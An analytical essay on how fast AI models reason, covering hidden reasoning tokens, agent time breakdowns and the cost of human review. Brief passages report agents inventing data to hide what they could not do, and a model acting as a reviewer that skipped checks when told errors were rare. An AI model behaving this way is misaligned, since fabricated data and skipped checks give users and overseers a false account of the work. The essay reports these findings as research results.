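Developers can often choose how much a model reasons. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI offered five levels, from none to extra high, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. The level changes how long the model tends to reason, but the length still varies between questions.

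Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that turning on extended thinking multiplied the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 to 20, depending on the amount of reasoning.

A limit on output tokens cuts the model off wherever it happens to be. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers, many of which the lower limit had cut short. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing. The model used only 2.9 more tokens on average, so a high limit doesn't mean a long wait. A user can also ask in the prompt for a certain amount of reasoning, but the model may not keep to it.

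### Visible speed

Visible speed is the number of answer tokens divided by the whole wait:

V / (T + N/g),

where V is the number of tokens in the answer, T the time to first token of any kind, N the number of all tokens, hidden and visible, and g the generation speed.

Ignoring the time to first token, a model that writes 10,000 hidden and 500 visible tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 210 seconds. The visible answer is about 375 words long, so the user receives 107 words a minute, which is slower than speech. At 750 tokens per second, the same process takes 14 seconds, and the user receives about 1,600 words a minute.

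The table applies this example to some of the speeds discussed earlier. The last column compares visible speed with Steinhardt's figure for human thinking.

| Generation speed, tokens per second | Human multiple, all tokens | Seconds for the answer | Visible words per minute | Human multiple, visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (Steinhardt's default forecast) | 5 | 250 | 90 | 0.24 |
| 50 (typical OpenAI flagship) | 6 | 210 | 107 | 0.29 |
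| 103 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 12 | 102 | 221 | 0.59 |
| 300 (GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, maximum) | 36 | 35 | 643 | 1.7 |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, maximum) | 90 | 14 | 1,607 | 4.3 |
| 1,040 (Steinhardt's purchasable forecast) | 125 | 10 | 2,229 | 5.9 |

When the time to first token is short, visible speed is generation speed multiplied by the answer's share of all tokens. Here that share is one in 21, so every multiple of human speed falls by a factor of 21. A service would have to generate 175 tokens per second to deliver this answer at the speed of human thought, which is faster than any of the flagship models measured earlier at standard speed.

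Visible speed is an average over the whole response time, so it doesn't describe what the user sees. For example, a model generating 50 tokens per second might spend 200 seconds on hidden reasoning, while the user sees no answer, and then write the whole answer in 10 seconds.

### The Kimi K2.6 response-time test

The Kimi K2.6 test of May 2026 shows how much hidden reasoning can reduce visible speed. Cerebras ran the model at 981 tokens per second but took 5.6 seconds to return a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt. Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds, according to Cerebras (2026). Visible speed on Cerebras was therefore about 89 tokens per second, which is 11 times human thinking speed, compared with 118 times at the full 981 tokens per second. On Moonshot's service it was about 3 tokens per second, or 137 words a minute.

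Neither response time seems to come from timing one complete response. Until November 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated response time with this formula:

input processing time + average reasoning tokens / reasoning speed + 500 / answer speed.

Artificial Analysis took the average number of reasoning tokens from a separate set of 60 prompts, which included personal and business queries as well as coding, maths and science problems. If it had no average for a model, it assumed 2,000 tokens.

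The company's later figures for Kimi show the average it used. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, the cloud company CoreWeave generated 200 tokens per second and spent 22.24 seconds on reasoning, or about 4,450 hidden tokens. Other providers' figures give the same number. On Cerebras, 4,450 hidden and 500 visible tokens would take 5.05 seconds, leaving about half a second to process the prompt.

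The figure of 89 visible tokens per second is therefore an estimate for an average question, with about nine hidden tokens for every visible one. It would be lower for a harder question. The comparison between services is more reliable than either absolute time because Artificial Analysis used the same number of hidden tokens for all of them.

The table shows how visible speed varied by service and with reasoning on or off. Moonshot's speed in May is inferred from its response time.

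| Service for Kimi K2.6 | Generation speed, tokens per second | Seconds for a 500-token answer | Visible tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, May 2026 | 981 | 5.6 | 89 |
| Moonshot, May 2026 | about 31 | 163.7 | 3.1 |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | 83 | 62.0 | 8.1 |
| Nebius, October 2026 | 263 | 20.1 | 25 |
| Nebius, reasoning off, autumn 2026 | 271 | 3.3 | 151 |

By October, Moonshot's service had more than doubled in speed, and the cloud company Nebius was generating 263 tokens per second. If Cerebras' speed had not changed, its lead over the next-fastest provider had shrunk from 6.7-fold to 3.7-fold.

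According to Artificial Analysis, Nebius could deliver 500 tokens in 3.3 seconds with reasoning turned off. Cerebras took longer with reasoning on, even though it generated tokens more than three times as fast. For an easy question, lowering the effort setting can therefore shorten the wait more than switching to a faster chip.

Models also differ in how much they write. Cerebras reports a response time of 17.5 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same measure. Kimi on Cerebras generated tokens 5.4 times as fast as Flash but finished its response only 3.1 times as fast. Flash generates about 180 tokens per second, so it could have written at most 2,700 hidden tokens in those 17.5 seconds, fewer than Kimi's 4,450.

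### How many tokens an answer takes

Reasoning made outputs much longer in 2025. GPT-4.1, which did not reason before answering, needed 7 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 72 million at high effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 130 million. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that records token use as well as accuracy, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold a year. If generation speed stayed the same, their responses would take about five times as long each year.

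Newer models also use fewer tokens to solve the same problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million tokens to reach that score, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million in December.

That is nearly nine times fewer tokens in eight months, while the speed of OpenAI's flagships hardly changed. The time saved was probably smaller, since o4-mini was a small model and may have generated each token faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

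These trends are compatible because developers also use longer reasoning to solve problems that earlier models could not. The table gives the average number of tokens per problem and how long it would take to generate them at two illustrative speeds, which are not those of the models listed.

| Model and task | Tokens per problem | At 50 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
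| Kimi K2.6, Artificial Analysis' 60 prompts, with a 500-token answer | 4,950 | 99 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard mathematics | 26,800 | 9 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6, hard mathematics | 59,200 | 20 minutes | 79 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hard mathematics | 62,800 | 21 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, hard mathematics, failed attempts only | 101,700 | 34 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

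The figures for hard mathematics come from *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) and are for the easiest of its four levels. At that level, Kimi used 59,200 tokens, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 times the number used to estimate the 5.6 seconds. Generating that many tokens would take about a minute even on Cerebras.

A model can generate more reasoning without making progress. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% and two other models' accuracy fell to zero.

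Some models wrote less on the hardest mathematics problems than on easier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. The researchers' simplest explanation is that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. A model can therefore produce a short response because it is efficient or because it abandoned its reasoning early.

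### Do hidden tokens count as thinking?

There is a strong case for counting hidden tokens when testing Steinhardt's forecast. His human rate came from people reporting the words that went through their heads while they silently solved problems, and a model's hidden reasoning is much closer to that than its final answer is. The question didn't arise when McKinney timed GPT-4 in 2023, because all of its output was visible.

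Hidden tokens are also necessary for some problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studied tasks that require a model to combine information from the whole input, such as deciding which of two values is more common in a long list. With reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro soon fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its hidden token count grew in proportion to the list's length.

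The researchers also argue mathematically that the tokens needed for these tasks must grow at least that fast. On simpler tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models did well without reasoning. When reasoning was available, they didn't use more of it as the lists grew. This suggests that the models didn't produce the extra tokens on the harder tasks merely out of habit.

The same experiment shows why a high token rate can mislead. On a list of 101 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to decide which value was more common, or about 80 to 90 per item. At 50 tokens per second, generating them would take nearly three minutes. A person could probably count the list in less time, even though the model would be "thinking" at 6 times human speed. On longer lists, the model was right only about 75% of the time.

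Wordy reasoning also distorts comparisons between models. If o4-mini and GPT-5.2 generated tokens at the same rate, their speeds would be the same multiple of human speed, but GPT-5.2 at low effort would match o4-mini's FrontierMath score in about a ninth of the time. People also vary in how many words they use for a thought, and a condensed thought can become about 11 times as long when they spell it out.

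Models and people both follow ideas that lead nowhere, and the words in those ideas would count towards a person's rate of inner speech too. A model's discarded reasoning therefore inflates its relative speed only if the model follows more such ideas than a person would, or describes them at greater length.

The number of tokens also can't show how good the reasoning is. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, models that wrote more tended to make less accurate claims, with a correlation of −0.58. Most of that correlation probably reflects puzzle difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to both more writing and more mistakes. But length had almost no correlation with a separate measure of how efficiently the reasoning reached its conclusions.

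Tokens per second, counting both hidden reasoning and visible output, is the right measure for checking whether models have reached the speeds projected in the 2023 post, but it is a poor guide to how much sooner they finish thinking about something.

### Visible words and solved problems

Visible words per second shows how long a user waits for a given amount of text, but it is a poor measure of thinking speed because it depends too much on the length of the answer. A model might generate 10,000 hidden tokens on a competition problem and then give a single number. At 50 tokens per second, its visible speed would be about one word every three minutes. If it explained the solution in 500 tokens, its visible speed would be several hundred times higher, even though it generated tokens at the same rate.

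Problems solved per hour avoids this difficulty and comes closest to what most customers want. For one chain of reasoning, and ignoring the time to first token, the number is

3,600 × a × g / N,

where a is the share of problems the model gets right, g the generation speed and N the average number of tokens per problem.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems without reasoning, using 300 tokens per problem, and 90% with reasoning, using 9,000 tokens per problem. At 50 tokens per second, it would give 180 correct answers an hour without reasoning and 18 with it. The total is higher without reasoning because the model attempts 30 times as many problems, but that doesn't help someone who needs answers to the 70% it fails to solve.

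A fair comparison of thinking speed has to use the same problems and the same required score, as Epoch AI's FrontierMath example does. At 50 tokens per second, a single stream of 43 million tokens would take about ten days, while 5 million would take 28 hours. By this measure, a model can become much faster by using fewer tokens, even if it doesn't generate them any faster.

Calculating how many times faster than people a model solves problems would require people's times on the same problems, and the multiple would vary by type of problem. It could even be zero. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2 solved none of the hardest puzzles, and a faster chip would not have changed that. A multiple that varies by type of problem fits Steinhardt's picture of a "sped-up worker" with uneven skills better than a single token rate does.

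### Several chains at once

An operator can also run many chains of reasoning in parallel. No chain becomes faster, but the chance that at least one succeeds goes up. If each chain solves a problem with probability p, and their failures are independent, n chains succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each chain has a 10% chance of finding the correct answer, 20 independent chains run in parallel have an 88% chance of finding it at least once, in about the time of one chain. Running them in sequence could take 20 times as long. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The system also needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easier for a program with tests than for an open-ended question.

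*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) used this approach on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. In one comparison, the researchers scored models on 5,000 generated solutions per problem. If each solution took 48,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, generating them one after another would take 56 days, or 16 minutes with enough chips to run them all at once.

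Parallel attempts didn't remove the need for long chains of reasoning. Three of the four models compared kept improving as the researchers let them write more, up to each model's limit. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. Some problems seem to require many steps in order, so running many short attempts may not replace a long one.

Systems can also divide a task instead of repeating it. Kimi K2.6 has a mode in which a coordinator splits a task among up to 300 copies, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. At 50 tokens per second each, 300 copies would produce 15,000 tokens per second, or 1,800 times human speed. That is their combined output, comparable to that of a staff of people working together, and each copy would still run at only 6 times human speed.

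### What a model can do in one forward pass

A token rate also leaves out the work a model does between tokens. At 50 tokens per second without drafting, each pass takes about 20 milliseconds. If a model can complete several steps of reasoning within one pass, counting its tokens understates how fast it thinks.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this by making models answer immediately, with no written reasoning. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

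Writing out both steps would take perhaps a dozen tokens, or a quarter of a second at 50 tokens per second. Most people would need longer than that just to recall the first fact. On questions like these, a model's speed advantage can be much larger than its token rate suggests, if it answers correctly.

The ability seems to depend on how well a model knows the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed to combine two invented facts. Those models are older than Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones may do better, but success with famous people and chemical elements doesn't show that a model could reason the same way about something it has just learned.

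Extra text can improve a model's answers even when it contains no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. One explanation is that the model uses the extra positions to do more calculations. The filler adds very little to the wait because the model processes the text of a prompt in parallel.

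Filler can't extend the longest chain of dependent steps, because that chain must fit within the model's layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this limit, which is the length of the longest path through a model's calculations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary model, that path ends when the model chooses a token. The next pass can build on that token and go through all the layers again, so written reasoning lets a model carry out far more steps in sequence than a single pass allows.

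So far, developers have made models better at hard problems largely by training them to use more passes. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to help models do many more steps in each pass. It also reports that reasoning within a single pass appears to be improving exponentially anyway, perhaps because models are getting larger. If so, a larger model could generate fewer tokens per second and still think faster.

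### How far reasoning can be compressed

The writer Gwern Branwen expects much of the reasoning that models write out today to prove unnecessary. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he argues that developers could remove unhelpful branches of that reasoning, train models to use terser wording, and give them larger vocabularies so that each token represents more text. A model could also reason with embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally, instead of words. Developers might then train another model to reproduce the result in a few forward passes.

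He also suggests running several short chains in parallel and keeping the best. He thinks such changes, together with faster and more specialised hardware, could cut the time for one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. That would be a 150-fold speedup on a service already generating about 1,500 tokens per second. The estimate is speculative. It assumes that many separate improvements would work together, and some of the hardware doesn't exist.

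The number of tokens needed to reach the same FrontierMath score fell nearly ninefold within eight months, with ordinary written reasoning, which supports the first part of his argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 80 tokens per list item, so there is plenty of room for further reductions.

The case for replacing nearly all written reasoning with a few passes is weaker. On the tasks in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, a model might use one token per item instead of 80, but the total number of tokens would still have to grow with the length of the list. Reasoning with embeddings could loosen that limit by carrying more information from each pass to the next, though the model would still have to run the passes one after another.

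The 2023 comparison depends on a link between tokens and thinking. That link would break if a model reasoned by passing embeddings from one step to the next instead of writing text. Such a model could think for minutes without writing anything, so its generation speed would be close to zero however quickly it was working.

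## From token speed to finished work

Steinhardt wrote that a model running at 125 times human speed could do a day of human thinking in minutes. But most jobs also include steps that faster generation doesn't shorten, such as running tests, loading web pages and waiting for someone's approval. In a test on professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the work 5.6 times as fast when it generated tokens up to 14 times as fast. The gain can almost disappear when a person also has to check the results.

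### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

1 / (1 − f + f/s),

where f is the share of the original time that this part takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Even if the part took no time at all, the whole job would be at most 1 / (1 − f) times as fast.

Suppose a worker spends 90% of an eight-hour day thinking and the other 48 minutes running experiments. If the worker thinks 5 times as fast, the thinking takes 86 minutes and the whole job takes about two and a quarter hours. At 125 times the speed, the thinking takes three and a half minutes, but the job takes 51 minutes because the experiments still take 48. Going from 5 to 125 times the speed makes the thinking 25 times as fast but the whole job only 2.6 times as fast.

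### Cerebras' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Cerebras sells the chips behind the fast tier, so it has a stake in the result. It ran both tiers through Codex on July 31, at medium reasoning effort, according to its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). Cerebras describes the tasks as a "quality-matched" sample but doesn't say how many there were.

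If generation really ran 14 times as fast and the tasks were completed 5.6 times as fast, generation must have taken about 88% of the original time. Infinitely fast generation would then complete the tasks about 9 times as fast as before. After the 14-fold speed-up, generation would take only about a third of the new total time, so doubling its speed again would raise the overall gain from 5.6-fold to 6.8-fold.

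However, the 14-fold speedup in generation was the advertised maximum. If generation ran only 8 times as fast, it accounted for 94% of the original time, and the limit on the overall speedup is about 16 times. The result suggests that these tasks consisted mostly of generation, but it doesn't determine the limit precisely.

Cerebras also reports a 6.9-fold gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, but it probably compared Sol with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If it compared Sol with itself, the same calculation would put generation at 92% of the original time and the limit on the gain at about 13-fold. Cerebras' August 27 announcement gives no baseline for the 6.9, but its August 13 announcement compares Sol on the fast tier with Fable 5. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes to answer all the questions and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes,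 a ratio of 7.0. The 6.9 figure counts only successful work on "matched" questions, which could easily explain the small difference.

Amdahl's law can't separate generation from other work in a comparison of two models, because one may write more tokens than the other. The software also differed, with Sol running in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Where an agent's time goes

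An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, writes some reasoning and a command, waits while a tool runs the command, and reads the result. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop in about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. A request took 4.3 minutes on average. Tools accounted for 60% of the total response time and the model for 41%, with a little overlap.

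Tool calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time per request was 0.3 seconds. Faster generation would therefore speed up most requests but do little for the long ones that take up most of the hours.

Over whole sessions, the agents spent 92% of the time waiting for the developer. Much of that was presumably nights and weekends when a session was left open. When the researchers capped each gap at an hour, waiting for the developer still took 64% of the time, tools took 21% and the model took 15%.

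The model's share of the time includes the wait before output as well as the writing of tokens. Codex generated text at a median of 61 tokens per second, 7.4 times human speed, but at only 34 when the wait of about 3.1 seconds before each step's output was included. The median Codex step produced 184 tokens, which take 3 seconds to write, so generating tokens 14 times as fast would shorten such a step by less than half.

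Reading the prompt probably explains only part of the wait. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models on their own chips. With earlier text kept in the cache, writing tokens took 91 to 98.6% of the model's time. Commercial services add network delays and queues. They may also delete a cache if the user is slow to reply, and then must reprocess the whole conversation. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the text reprocessed after such cache misses was 3.8 times the amount of new text.

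Other researchers have measured different kinds of work:

- Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed ten agent applications and found that tools and other software took as much time as the model, or more, in five of them.
- *SPORK* (2026) covers web research and tasks that query company databases.
- *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers coding and answering questions from stored documents.
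- *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time needed to start the agent and its isolated workspace, which was 31 to 48% of the total for coding tasks.

The last column of the table shows the greatest possible gain if the model took no time at all.

| Work | Time outside the model | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Querying company databases (*SPORK*) | 16% | 6.3 times |
| General assistant tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | up to 29% | 3.5 times or more |
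| Web research (*SPORK*) | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Coding benchmarks (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 39% | 2.6 times |
| Coding tasks, including start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 times |
| Developers' coding requests (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Answering questions from documents (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 62% | 1.6 times |
| Operating a desktop computer (Chang and colleagues) | over 70% | under 1.4 times |
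| Developers' whole sessions, gaps capped at an hour (Zhu and colleagues) | 86% | 1.2 times |
| Automated machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | 90% | 1.1 times |

These shares depend on the set-up as well as the task. The model's share of the time rises if the model is slow and falls if a tool, such as a test suite, is slow. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), for example, calls to the model took most of the time when agents operated a desktop computer, and one task lasted more than 40 minutes. Chang and colleagues found the reverse a year later with a different model and agent. Even so, none of the independent measurements would allow the 9-fold gain implied by Cerebras' GDPval result, let alone a 125-fold gain.

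### Shortening the other parts

Developers have started to speed up the rest of the agent loop because its delays became noticeable once models were fast. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, where generation speed rose from about 65 tokens per second to nearly 1,000 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Each step of an agent's work was a separate request, and OpenAI's servers processed the full conversation every time. This overhead had hardly mattered with slower models, but now users were waiting for the CPUs that handled requests rather than for the chips that ran the model.

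OpenAI responded by keeping one connection open for the whole task and holding the conversation in memory. The agent then sends only what is new, some safety checks skip text they have already covered, and billing happens while the next step runs. Early customers reported that their agents finished up to 40% faster. OpenAI says its changes for Codex-Spark cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and the time to first token by half. Cline, which makes a coding agent, measured gains of about 15% on simple tasks and 39% on complex ones in its own test, according to InfoQ.

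Tools are harder to speed up. Running several at once helps only when none needs another's result, and *SPORK* reports that 15 to 25% of calls can run alongside the previous one. The paper's method guesses the next call and starts it before the model has finished writing. Chang and colleagues cut total search time by 19% by reusing earlier search results. But these methods don't shorten a test suite or an experiment that takes an hour to run.

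### Agents and people on the same tasks

Agents can finish tasks far sooner than people, not counting failures or time spent checking the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers, three per task, with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. This was partly because they wrote programs for almost everything, even design work that people did by hand on screen.

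The agents' work was worse, however, and they sometimes invented data to hide what they couldn't do. The freelancers could also use AI tools. Those who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24.3% more efficiently, while those who handed the work over to AI were slowed down by 17.7%, mainly because they had to check and debug the results. The freelancers weren't randomly assigned to these approaches, so differences between people or tasks may explain some of that gap.

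GDPval's creators calculated how much time remains to be saved once an expert reviews everything. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put the average time for an expert to do a task at 404 minutes, based on the experts' own reports, and the time to review a model's attempt at 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, at about 4.5 minutes per task. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse, the average time is

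4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Asking the model again until it succeeds raises this to 1.39 times. GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the experts, but its work was preferred so rarely that trying it once made the work slower overall.

Faster generation would barely increase this gain. If GPT-5 had finished 5.6 times faster, as Sol did in Cerebras' test, the gain would have risen from 1.12 to 1.13. If experts had accepted 80% of its work instead of 39%, the gain would have been about 2.1.

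The calculation understates the model's benefit in one respect, because it treats every losing attempt as worthless. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore calculates a range. If losing attempts took no time to fix, the work would go about 3.6 times as fast. Instant generation would raise that only to 3.7, because review alone takes 27% as long as the original task. The calculation also overstates the benefit in some ways, since it assumes that reviewers catch every serious mistake and leaves out the harm from any they miss.

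Longer tasks show the same pattern. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 large software projects. *BixBench3* (2026) gives the agents' time limits as 2 to 10 hours and estimates that human experts would need 40 to 400 hours. An agent that finished a 40-hour project in two hours would be 20 times as fast, but the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the projects. If agents solved 30% and a person had to redo the rest from scratch, the average time per project would fall only from 40 hours to 30, even if checking took no time.

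A model's "time horizon" is a widely quoted measure of the length of task it can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, so the horizon doesn't show how fast the model works. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less time.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also timed experienced software developers working with and without AI. It assigned tasks to the two conditions at random, and the times include checking and correcting the AI's work. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first experiment and 4% less for new recruits. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect.

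METR (2026) considers the second experiment unreliable and believes the true gain was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. An agent's running time therefore isn't always lost time for its user.

A service that combines AI with human workers was about twice as fast as freelancers and produced better results, according to its makers. *Tendem* (2026) reports a median of 16.5 hours from order to delivery, compared with 35 hours for freelancers hired through the website Upwork. Finding a worker took a few hours of that time in each case.

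### Experiments and supervision

Steinhardt anticipated that simulated workers would still need human oversight and would still have to collect data from the world, which takes time however fast they run. He expected the largest effects on tasks that suit a model's skills, need only data that is quick to collect, and either split into parts the model can do reliably or have results a computer can check. Mathematics was his clearest example, because it needs no experiments and proofs can be checked. He expected people to keep choosing the experiments and judging the results in machine-learning research.

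In Chang and colleagues' study, experiments took 90% of the automated research agent's time, so even infinitely fast thinking would have cut the total time by only 10%. A faster model could still help by choosing better experiments or needing fewer of them, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for.

Speed can also shorten the time an agent spends waiting for its user. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Cerebras said tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can turn to something else. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, which may include the time the person took to notice that the agent had finished. But people still have to make the decisions. When OpenAI uses its fast tier to diagnose failures in its own systems, engineers remain responsible for judgment and for deploying fixes.

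Human review falls further behind as models speed up. In the 109 minutes that an expert took to review one GDPval attempt, a model at 125 times human speed could do as much thinking as a person does in 227 hours, or more than five working weeks. People would have to check much less of the work, or let other models check it.

Lijo tested the second option with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Lijo had put a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Automated review can be thorough, at least where the right answer is on file, but the reviewer needs accurate information about how reliable the work is.
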